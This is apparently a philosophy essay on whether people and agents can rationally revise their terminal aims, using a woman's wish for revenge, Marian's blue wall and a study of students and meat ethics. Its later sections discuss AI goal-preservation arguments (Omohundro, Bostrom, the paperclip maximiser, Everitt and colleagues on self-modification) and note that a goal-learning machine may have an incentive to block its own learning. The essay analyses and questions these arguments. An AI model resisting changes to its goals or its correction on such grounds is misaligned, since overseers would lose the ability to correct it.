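Martin, for example, wants to be a good father for its own sake. He has always thought this meant earning enough to pay for the best schools, but he decides that it means being at home while his children are young. He now sees being at home as what being a good father consists in, not as a means to becoming one later. He can therefore want it for its own sake too, and he no longer sees any point in the extra money.

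Henry Richardson developed this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Someone whose aims are vague or conflict can specify what each one requires, and when, until they fit together. If Martin is also devoted to his work as a surgeon, he might decide to be home by six except in emergencies. Richardson thinks this search for coherence can also give people reasons to abandon an aim they cannot fit with the rest.

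A Humean will ask why one way of filling in the details is better than another. If Martin chose to be at home because he enjoys his children's company, another desire settled the matter, and if none of his desires favoured either option, he seems just to have picked one. Richardson's supporters could say that Martin might be wrong about what makes a good father even if all his desires fitted together. Accepting this would be a significant concession for a Humean. But what makes a good father depends partly on what children need, and a Humean can admit that people make mistakes about such matters of fact. This sort of reasoning also works only on vague aims, so it could not help someone whose one ambition is to own every British stamp issued in 1912.

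### Learning what matters by trying things

In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argued that people learn what matters much as they learn what the world is like, by generalising from experience. A woman who reluctantly agrees to help at a hospice may find one afternoon after another worthwhile, and conclude that this kind of work is worth doing. On Millgram's view, her satisfaction is evidence about the work rather than her reason for doing it. He thought people need to be able to learn this way because they keep meeting situations their upbringing has not prepared them for.

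If wanting something means seeing it as good in some way, a person might learn from experience that it is not as good as it seemed. In his chapter in Lauria and Deonna's collection, Peter Railton treats learning as part of the nature of desire as well as belief. On his account, someone who wants a thing has a favourable expectation of it, which she revises when the thing turns out better or worse.

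A simple formula from the psychology of learning shows how this could work:

new value = old value + a × (experience − old value),

where a is how quickly the person learns. Suppose a man expects a sailing boat to be worth 10 to him, but each weekend on it is worth only 2. If a is 0.5, the value he gives it falls to 6 after one weekend, 4 after two and 3 after three.

A Humean could reply that the man wanted the boat only because he thought he would enjoy it, so he has learned something about means. This seems right about most people who want boats. It is less convincing about the woman at the hospice, who might still go on days when she expects to come home miserable.

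Millgram faces a more serious problem, because satisfaction can be misleading. A mother with severe depression may feel nothing when she sees her children, but this is not evidence that they don't matter. A bully may find that every act of cruelty is more fun than he had hoped. If we learned what was worth doing from experience alone, he would have excellent evidence that cruelty was worth pursuing. Millgram's supporters can say that the mother's illness and the bully's character make their reactions unreliable. But it seems we can know that the bully's pleasure is unreliable only if we already know that cruelty is not worth pursuing.

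### Taking up an aim before one can appreciate it

People sometimes acquire an aim because they need one. Schmidtz calls an end "maieutic", from the Greek word for midwifery, if a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. A widower with nothing to get up for might look for something to care about. He tries a choir, then an allotment, and after a year he wants his vegetables to thrive for their own sake. Humeans can easily accept this, because his search began with a wish for a fuller life.

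His original reason, however, was a reason to care about something, which didn't have to be vegetables. It resembles the doctor's advice that Anna's anger is bad for her heart, because it could justify him in cultivating the aim without showing that its object is worth wanting. And if he stayed away from the pub because he thought drinking was a poor thing to live for, he was relying on a judgement about worth that his need for an aim doesn't explain.

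Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), considers people who believe that something is worth caring about but cannot yet fully see why. A student takes a class in classical music, finds it dull, and promises herself chocolate if she stays awake to the end of the symphony. She wants to love the music for what it is, so she would be disappointed if she still needed the chocolate at the end of the course. Callard calls the student's reason "proleptic" because it rests on a value that she anticipates but doesn't yet grasp. For now, the chocolate helps keep her going.

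The student thinks there is something in the music that she can't hear yet, and she judges her progress by whether she is beginning to hear it. A pill that made her enjoy any noise would not satisfy her, as it might if she only wanted to become a music lover like the people she admires. Her desire therefore depends on a belief about the music's worth, and a Humean has to show that this belief came from something she already cared about.

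A recruit to a cult may also expect to understand later. A year later, he and the student will both say they now see what they were missing, so their satisfaction can't show which of them has learned something. It may help to ask how each of them changed. Franklin and colleagues report the view that unconscious influences on preferences are wrong because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences, whereas learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable. The student could find out how the class had affected her and still love the music as much. The recruit might have doubts if he learned why the group had kept him short of sleep. But some recruits know this and stay, so the test is only rough.

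### Judging that an aim is not worth having

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that a desire lies behind every intentional action, but denied that this helps Humeans much. Some desires, such as hunger, simply come over us. Others are what he calls motivated desires, which we reach by deliberating. A man of thirty who realises he will need money at seventy may come to want to save. Nagel thinks he can want this because he has recognised a reason to do it, without any earlier desire about his old age. Similarly, someone might want to help a stranger just because she sees that the stranger needs help.

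Smith agrees that this may be possible but thinks that Nagel describes it badly. Smith's argument from direction of fit implies that no belief is a motive, but a belief could still explain a desire. When someone concludes that the street is wet because it is raining, her premises explain her conclusion, but they are not her motives for believing it. People who do have a motive for believing something are usually guilty of wishful thinking. In the same way, seeing that a stranger needs help might make it rational for her to want to help him. The real disagreement between Nagel and the Humeans is therefore about whether any standard of rationality connects beliefs directly with desires, and Smith thinks we can't settle this by showing that beliefs are not motives.

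In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon calls an attitude "judgement-sensitive" if an ideally rational person would have it when she judged that there was enough reason for it, and would lose it when she judged that there was not. He thinks that intentions, fears and much of what we call wanting are judgement-sensitive, unlike hunger. A man who has decided that his old computer is adequate may still catch himself reading advertisements for new ones. On Scanlon's view, the man feels an urge to buy a new computer but does not see a reason to.

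Humeans will ask what is irrational about continuing to want something that one judges not worth wanting. Grzankowski's account of recalcitrant emotions would supply an answer if a desire were fitting only when its object was desirable, but Humeans don't accept that condition. Smith can answer that such a person is failing by her own standards, because on his view she believes she would not want the thing if she were fully rational. He also expects fully rational people to all end up wanting the same things, but it is not clear why they would, since a sadist might be consistent, well informed and very reflective and still enjoy hurting people.

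Derek Parfit tried to show that an aim can be irrational even when it involves no mistake of fact and no inconsistency. He imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose an agonising operation on a Tuesday over a much less painful one on a Wednesday. He knows that the pain will be just as bad, and that when Tuesday comes he will mind it as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational. If so, people can have reasons to care about something regardless of what they want.

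Sharon Street defended the man. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that disputes her argument, she distinguishes two ways of understanding him. On the first, his preferences change at midnight and he regrets having arranged the operation. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict, which a Humean can criticise without condemning the indifference. On the second, he doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he has it. It is then doubtful that he is in agony, and he may be sensible to book the operation for a Tuesday. Street thinks his attitude looks absurd mainly because we don't imagine him in enough detail. If somebody really were like this and perfectly consistent, she would say he had no reason to change.

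Parfit's supporters might reply that the man draws an arbitrary line, but people do that all the time without anyone thinking them irrational. A mother, for example, may care more about whether her son is happy on his birthday than on the day after. Parfit's man seems to go wrong by ignoring something as bad as agony. That is a judgement about what is worth caring about, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that such judgements can be correct independently of what people value.

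Humeans still have to explain why people so often lose an aim when they judge it isn't worth having. Sinhababu thinks moral judgements usually begin with feelings. When a situation horrifies someone, it looks horrible to him, so he comes to believe it is bad, much as he believes a lemon is yellow because it looks yellow. The emotional disposition that caused his horror can also move him to prevent the situation. His belief and his new aim would then share a cause, and neither would have produced the other. When people acquire a moral belief from an argument, Sinhababu would explain any new aim by an earlier desire, such as a desire not to do wrong.

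### Students who read an argument against eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, tested whether a moral argument would change what people do. In 2017 they divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes in California into two groups. One group read an article in which James Rachels argues that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. These students discussed the article for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film showing such farms. The other group had similar teaching about giving to charity.

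Two of the researchers, Cokelet and Singer, expected the first group to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because he had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but reported eating it about as often.

After the classes, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The 13,642 campus food receipts obtained for 495 of the students showed that the meat group had also cut down on meat. The effect lasted at least several weeks, but the researchers could identify only one student who had clearly become a vegetarian.

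In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) report repeating the experiment in 2019 with 730 students and showing the film in only half of the discussion groups. The share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, whether or not they had seen the film. At the end of the discussion, 39 per cent anonymously pledged to avoid such meat for 24 hours. The researchers had receipts for only 113 students, whom they compared with 226 who had not taken the classes. The table shows what percentage of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat.

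| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, class on charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2017, class on meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2019, no class | 52% | 53% |
| 2019, class on meat without the film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, class on meat with the film | 51% | 37% |

The fall among students who did not see the film could easily be due to chance. When the researchers also counted smaller purchases, the fall was from 30 to 25 per cent, which was only just statistically detectable.

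Other attempts to change people's diets have had mixed results. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil and others in which economics students bought less meat after a class on climate and health but slowly returned to their old habits, although a later three-year study of similar teaching found a lasting change. In three randomised experiments, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat and animal products*, found that even very large changes in what people intended to eat did not change what they ate. A recent review concluded that no way of persuading people to eat fewer animal products was well validated, but Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticises the reviewers' treatment of missing data and exclusion of small studies.

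Even if the classes did change what students ate, they may not have given anyone a new terminal aim. Most of the students probably disliked animal suffering already, and Rachels may only have led them to apply an aim they already had to their food. He could have done this by convincing them that buying a burger contributes to the suffering, which is a belief about means, or by getting them to think about facts they usually ignored.

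The receipts give Humeans modest support. Seeing the film did not change the students' opinions but may have changed what they bought, as Sinhababu would expect if vivid images strengthen desires. The students' opinions also predicted their purchases surprisingly poorly. In the 2017 classes the correlation was only −0.13, so differences of opinion accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in how much meat students bought. If the argument had worked mainly by convincing them that eating meat was wrong, one might expect a stronger correlation. But the 2019 sample was too small to show that the film had an effect of its own, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire may not have measured opinions accurately.

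A Humean might also mention an odd result from the charity classes. Students who had read Singer's argument against spending money on luxuries were less inclined to say they would avoid such spending than students who had not read it. One explanation that Schwitzgebel and colleagues consider is that the students who read it had a more vivid idea of what they would have to give up.

A better test would be to offer the students meat grown in a laboratory without any suffering. If they had cut down only to reduce suffering, they should be willing to buy it. A student who still refused, and who had no worries about health or the climate, might have come to see avoiding meat as an end in itself. Even then, she might have acquired this aim from a vegetarian classmate rather than from Rachels's argument.

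### Which of these could reach Anna's wish for revenge?

If the will is genuine, it matters how Anna would describe what she wanted. If she wanted whoever forged it to suffer, then she, like Clare, has no one to pursue. But if she wanted her brother to suffer, she still has a target, though she has lost her justification.

In the version of the story in which Ben is guilty, she needs a different reason to give up revenge. Thinking vividly about his suffering might end her wish, as it apparently did at the family dinner. But Brandt would insist that she think just as vividly about the other facts, including the afternoon Ben spent at their father's desk practising their father's signature. If she does, she may want revenge more than ever. A friend who reminds her only of Ben's tears may be kind, but he is not helping her find out what she would want if she attended to all the relevant facts.

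She could ask what she means by revenge. If she wants Ben to "pay for it", she may decide that he has to know what he is paying for. Losing his job over an unrelated complaint would then not count, but a full confession in front of the family might. This could change her aim a good deal without requiring a new desire. The question won't help if she already knows that all she wants is for Ben to be miserable.

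The dinner also gave her a small sample of what she had been working for, and she didn't like it. If Millgram is right, this is some evidence that revenge is not worth having. But another woman in her place might have enjoyed it, and by the same reasoning she would have some evidence that revenge was worth having. Anna could dismiss the other woman's pleasure as spite only if she had some other reason to think that revenge was bad.

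Or she might know someone who forgave a worse wrong, and suspect that this person understands something she doesn't. She can't yet see what is good about forgiving Ben, and she would find it humiliating to try. She could still begin by answering his letters. Her doctor's warning might get her started, as chocolate does for the music student, but she would be hoping to understand what is good about forgiving him.

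Anna would be hardest to persuade if she had thought everything through, knew exactly what she wanted, enjoyed seeing Ben humiliated and had no interest in becoming more forgiving. Her friends could still tell her that his suffering is not worth wanting. Street would say that this gives her no reason to stop wanting it unless it follows from something she already values. Parfit would say that it might be true whatever she values, and that she would then be making the same kind of mistake as the man who doesn't care what happens to him on Tuesdays.

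## Does having a terminal aim give you a reason to keep it?

Anna's friends tell her that Ben's suffering is not worth wanting. Suppose she answers that she had better not listen, because if they persuade her, Ben will get away with it. Given what she wants, this is quite a good argument. She thinks Ben has a 0.6 chance of being ruined while she is pursuing him and a 0.05 chance if she loses interest. Giving up her aim would therefore reduce the chance of his ruin as much as losing all her documents would.

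AI researchers have made the same argument about agents in general. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions are still working towards it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this "goal-content integrity". He applies the argument only to terminal aims, since an intelligent agent will often change its instrumental aims as it learns more. He also thinks that for some agents, keeping their aims could matter more than survival. If a program can copy itself, the loss of one copy need not matter, provided that another keeps pursuing the same goal.

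*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) explains the argument with a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Something prompts it to consider whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two aims, and since it hasn't changed its aim yet, it judges them by the number of paperclips. Switching would nearly always lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps its old aim.

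In the usual human example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some if he took it. He isn't tempted by the thought that he would then be getting what he wanted.

This example makes the argument look better than it is, because Gandhi also believes that killing is wrong. Rhys Southan, who wrote *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, points out that someone with that belief may have a reason not to become a killer, but a general argument about rational agents can't assume that they all have moral beliefs. One of Bostrom's imaginary agents cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Its only reason to refuse a pill that would end its interest in sand would be that the sand would then go uncounted.

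People don't protect everything they want. A commenter on the LessWrong post *To what degree do we have goals* would refuse to press a button that removed a desire for peace on earth, but would press one that removed a desire for heroin "and then consider the problem solved". Anna could ask herself whether she would press a button that ended her wish for revenge. Her wish is more like a craving if she would press it with relief, but it is the sort of aim that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind if she would refuse because Ben would escape punishment.

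### When changing an aim serves it

Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent might deliberately change a terminal aim. If other agents can see what it wants, they may trust it more if it wants something else. Other agents may also care what it wants, and reward or punish it accordingly. The agent may want to become an agent with certain values, such as compassion. Finally, part of its aim may take up more memory than that part is likely to be worth, though people rarely have this problem.

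Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, focus on trust. In one of their examples, a machine promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it rather than mean. Alice has no reason to believe the promise, because she can see that the machine would gain nothing by rewarding her once she has been nice. If the machine visibly changed itself so that it hated breaking promises, she would believe it, and the machine would do better even by its old standards. This works only if Alice's behaviour matters to the machine and she can see at least part of what it wants.

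In Häggström's more extreme example, a more powerful machine, devoted to ecosystems, captures the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip machine rewrites its goal. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the standard argument implies that a pure maximiser would never knowingly choose an action that would alter its utility function, but this machine does.

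An agent can also approve of every change to its aims and still end up opposed to what it first wanted. Miller and colleagues imagine that the paperclip machine forms an alliance with a machine that wants drawing pins. To secure the alliance, each changes itself to care equally about both. A third machine, which loves drawing pins and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its aims. By their new standards, the extra drawing pins would more than make up for the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the first machine comes to hate paperclips. It could have prevented this by making sure, when it first changed, that it would reject any later change that was bad by its original standard.

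Something similar could happen to a lawyer who joins a firm to pay for his charity work. He lets himself become devoted to the firm because his partners will trust him more if he does, and five years later he gives up the charity for the firm's sake.

Anna's wish for revenge could likewise give her a reason to get rid of it. Suppose nothing would hurt Ben more than being disinherited by Anna's mother, who would disinherit him if she were sure that Anna had sincerely forgiven him and wasn't just pursuing a quarrel. If her mother can always tell when Anna is pretending, Anna has a reason to learn to forgive him. But she would be forgiving Ben in order to ruin him, so she wouldn't have discovered anything wrong with revenge. In most of these exceptions, too, the agent changes its aim because the change serves the old one, not because it has found that the old one wasn't worth having.

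### Could an intelligent agent see that its aim was bad?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that if a superintelligent machine surpassed people at every kind of thinking, it would also surpass them at ethics. They therefore expect it to realise that it should not kill everyone to make paperclips.

Häggström agrees that such a machine could think about its terminal aims, but expects it to change them rarely, if ever, outside special cases like the ultimatum. It could understand and believe that killing everyone would reduce pleasure in the world, and still not care.

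The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine built to maximise paperclips couldn't recognise that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that if it did, it had never had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier.

We could describe Anna's change of heart in the same way. If she gives up revenge because she judges that it isn't worth wanting, then perhaps her aim of making Ben suffer was always conditional on her thinking it worthwhile. This could be true of her, just as Roberta may always have wanted to do whatever was right. But if we describe every such change this way, the claim that agents don't give up their terminal aims for reasons becomes true by definition, and we can't use it to predict what Anna will do.

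Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that an agent can have a stable goal of this kind, which might be false if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true. But Anna could have a reason to give up revenge even if they aren't all true, because reasons that move her need not move every possible intelligence. It would be enough if people could sometimes recognise what is worth wanting and respond to it.

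### Marian and the blue wall

Southan, Ward and Semler criticise the argument on its own terms. They accept that keeping an aim normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that means-rationality requires the agent to keep it.

In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this aim before she finishes unless she presses a button on the first day. Suppose she paints all Monday, doesn't press the button, and goes swimming on Tuesday. She was working on her aim on Monday, and by the time she neglected the wall on Tuesday, she no longer wanted it blue. She seems never to have neglected the means to her aim while she had it.

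They don't predict that agents will give up their aims, so they need not disagree with Gallow, who finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards keeping one's desires, even randomly chosen ones. A rational agent could be more likely to keep an aim even if giving it up would not be irrational.

A critic replied online that Marian makes her mistake on Monday, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall, and she knows she won't get one unless she goes on wanting it. So she is refusing to take a necessary means to her end.

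The paper anticipates this objection and accepts that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure on Monday that she would lack the means on Tuesday, for example by throwing away her only brush. But it makes an exception when the means is the aim itself, because if she lets her aim lapse, she will never fail at an aim she still has. The critic answers that means-irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the person later counts as having failed.

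The critic seems to be right about this. Suppose a man wants his daughter to inherit his house and knows that it will go to his brother unless he signs a will. He keeps putting it off, and dies. When the house goes to his brother, he no longer has any aims, so, like Marian, he doesn't fail at an aim he has at the time. Yet he clearly neglected the means to something he wanted. He made that mistake before he died, so the comparison holds even if his wish still counts after his death and Marian's stops counting when she loses it.

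*An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out John Broome's account of means-rationality, which helps to show what is wrong with Marian. Suppose you intend an end, and you believe that it won't come about without a certain means and that this means won't come about unless you intend it now. Broome says that rationality then requires you to intend the means. Marian meets these conditions on Monday. She intends the wall to be blue, believes that this depends on pressing the button, and knows that she won't press it unless she decides to. If she doesn't intend to press it, she violates the requirement, whatever she wants on Tuesday.

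But she could also satisfy Broome's requirement by no longer intending the wall to be blue. Suppose she steps back on Monday afternoon and decides that the wall looked better white. She then has no use for the button, and the requirement doesn't imply that she should have kept her aim. So Southan, Ward and Semler are right that she can abandon an aim without being means-irrational, but not if she still wants a blue wall while knowingly letting that wish lapse.

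She would make much the same mistake if she took a pill to stop wanting a blue wall, since she would have to decide to take it while she still wanted one. She might have a good excuse, such as wanting even more to stop ruining her weekends. But if she just comes to think that the wall looked better white, she doesn't decide to get rid of her aim.

### Today's aims or tomorrow's?

When Marian asks what will happen if she doesn't press the button, she could judge the result by what she wants now or by what she will want then. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that this choice strongly affects whether an agent will change its own goals.

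Suppose a blue wall is worth 10 to Marian now. If she presses the button, she has only a 0.9 chance of finishing the wall on Tuesday, because it might rain. If she doesn't press it, she will want to spend Tuesday swimming instead. Swimming will then be worth 10 to her, and she is certain to manage it, but she doesn't care about it now.

If she judges by today's aims, pressing the button scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and not pressing it scores 0. If she judges by the aims she will have on Tuesday, pressing still scores 9, but not pressing scores 10. If she judges by today's aims but forgets that losing her aim will affect what she does, she expects to go on painting in either case, and both options seem to score 9.

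| How Marian judges Tuesday | Presses the button | Doesn't press it |
|---|---|---|
| By today's aims, foreseeing what she will do | 9 | 0 |
| By the aims she will have on Tuesday | 9 | 10 |
| By today's aims, assuming she will paint anyway | 9 | 9 |

Everitt and colleagues call agents of these three types "realistic", "hedonistic" and "ignorant". To compare the first two over a longer period, let h<sub>k</sub> be everything that has happened by step k, let u<sub>0</sub> be the agent's present utility function, and let u<sub>k</sub> be the one it will have at step k. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Slightly simplified, the realistic agent tries to maximise the expected value of

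Σ γ<sup>k</sup> × u<sub>0</sub>(h<sub>k</sub>),

and the hedonistic agent tries to maximise the expected value of

Σ γ<sup>k</sup> × u<sub>k</sub>(h<sub>k</sub>).

The hedonistic agent can always get the highest possible score by adopting a utility function that gives 1 to everything. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In one of the paper's examples, a program meant to play chess finds a bug that lets it change its utility function in this way. It then has no reason to play well. Similarly, Marian could learn to want whatever was going to happen on Tuesday anyway, which would be better than learning to want a swim she might miss if she overslept.

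The realistic agent would leave the bug alone because it can foresee that it would otherwise win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent changes itself only in ways that leave it doing what its original utility function rates most highly. The ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it changes, so it may damage its own aims by accident. Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds for an agent that foresees how a change would affect its behaviour and judges the results by its present aims.

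Southan, Ward and Semler do not recommend the hedonistic rule. Southan says that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything, and claims only that it doesn't dissatisfy anything. Whether Marian gives up the wall or finishes it, she never neglects an aim she has at the time, so by that measure neither choice is better. But using this measure still means judging Tuesday by the aims she has on Tuesday, and someone who on Monday wants a blue wall has no obvious reason to do that.

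Neither rule is entirely convincing for people. If we judged only by our future aims, we should be eager to take a pill that would make us delighted to live in a cupboard. But judging only by present aims can seem too narrow. Bostrom mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one because they expect to come to love the child for its own sake. Given what such a woman wants now, a baby may mean mostly expense and lost sleep. Bostrom suggests that she may already want to become someone who cares about another person for their own sake, or may want the experience of being a parent. She would then have reason, even by her present aims, to have the child. This is probably true of many parents, though some may think that what they will care about later matters too.

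### Refusing a pill and refusing to listen

The argument for keeping an aim you already have best supports resisting interference with it. If Anna's cousin offers her a drug that makes people forgiving, her wish for revenge gives her a reason to refuse it. She would also have a reason to refuse if she doubted whether she should want revenge, because the drug would change her mind without her learning anything about Ben or whether his suffering was worth wanting.

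More worryingly, the argument can also support refusing to consider reasons. A student who loves burgers might avoid reading Rachels's article because she has heard that it puts people off meat. Everitt and colleagues note a similar problem with machines meant to learn better goals. If a machine's utility function changes as it learns, and it judges the future by its current function, it will have an incentive to stop itself from learning. Anna would do much the same if she stayed away from a family dinner for fear of feeling sorry for Ben.

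But the fact that Anna might give up revenge if she listens to her friends is no evidence that revenge is worth having. A laboratory report might convince a collector that the painting he is certain is a Vermeer is a forgery. He now thinks it would be a mistake to change his mind, but that gives him no reason to think the report is wrong. If there are reasons for and against terminal aims, as there are for beliefs, Anna has no better grounds for ignoring her friends than the collector has for ignoring the report.

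Followers of Hume will say that the comparison fails because there is no fact about whether revenge is worth wanting, so Anna can't miss one. They can still criticise her for refusing to hear anything in Ben's favour. She wants to punish him for forging the will, and her friends may know that it was genuine.

Changing one's mind because of reasons is different from taking a pill to change it. Taking a pill is an action, so Anna can ask whether it would lead to more of what she wants. When she concludes that Ben's suffering isn't worth wanting, she isn't choosing that conclusion for its effects. The argument could give her a reason to avoid a conversation that might lead her to this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion would be wrong or that she shouldn't act on it.

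Neither side in the debate claims otherwise. By "intelligence", Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows that Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays could have plenty of this skill and still be irrational. Southan, Ward and Semler also set ends-rationality aside, because they are replying to people concerned with means-rationality. They think it is obvious that an agent that chose its ends based on reasons might change them.

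Suppose Anna has concluded that revenge on Ben isn't worth wanting, but she still wants it. Omohundro's argument seems to give her a reason to keep the wish, since she is less likely to make Ben suffer if she loses it. This is hard to believe. On one view, the reasons for a means come from the reasons for its end. Keeping the wish would be a means to making Ben suffer, so if nothing counts in favour of his suffering, nothing counts in favour of keeping the wish for that purpose. On this view, having a terminal aim is never enough to give someone a reason to keep it.

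On a desire-based theory, the wish does give her some reason to keep it. But she may have a stronger reason to get rid of it if it conflicts with most of what she wants, as a desire for heroin often does.

### People who are unsure what they want

Unlike the paperclip machine, which has a clearly defined aim, people often don't know exactly what they want. Bostrom thinks this may be why we are often happy to let our values drift. Häggström says that because we can't see our own aims clearly, we try out different ones and are easily influenced by other people. He suggests that a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to buy his next dose of heroin is one of the closest human approximations to the machine.

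If Anna isn't sure whether she wants Ben to suffer or only to hear him admit what he did, she can't tell which changes in her aims to resist. She might turn down his offer to confess for fear that it would soften her, and so miss what she had wanted all along. For her, thinking about her aims is a means to achieving them, even though it may change them.

Gloor defines a "life goal" as a terminal objective that someone has learned to pursue with an "optimizing mindset". Someone with a life goal tries to prevent changes to it, pursues it in every part of her life, and looks for better ways to achieve it. He contrasts this with a doctor who cares a great deal about saving lives at the hospital but never considers how to save more over her career or by giving to charity. He doesn't think adopting a life goal comes naturally to people, and he regards having one as optional.

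Gloor's definition of a life goal includes protecting the objective, so people protect their life goals by definition. But a person can want something for its own sake without making it a life goal. Anna might want Ben to suffer whenever she thinks of him, and occasionally act on that desire, without trying to make sure she still has it next year. Omohundro's argument might give her a reason to try, but it would be a poor predictor of what she will do.

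Gloor also points out that a life goal need not have fixed contents. Someone might aim to live by whatever values she would hold after long reflection in good conditions. To protect that aim, she would have to resist drugs and flattery but stay open to argument. She could keep the same life goal while changing her mind about nearly everything else.

Some life goals seem to rest on an emotion that has narrowed what a person can imagine wanting. Gloor describes someone with agoraphobia whose life goal is to spend happy moments close to her house. She seems to have adopted it to cope with her fear, and might not want it otherwise. He finds it harder to judge the heroine of the film *Kill Bill*, who organises her life around killing the man who shot her and murdered people she loved. Her obsession looks unhealthy, but she has a lot to be angry about.

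Even so, Gloor is strongly inclined to respect people's life goals. He has doubts when someone has not seriously considered the alternatives and could not fairly explain why others object to her goal, especially if the goal makes her or others miserable. If Anna won't let her friends finish a sentence about Ben, she probably couldn't explain their objections fairly.
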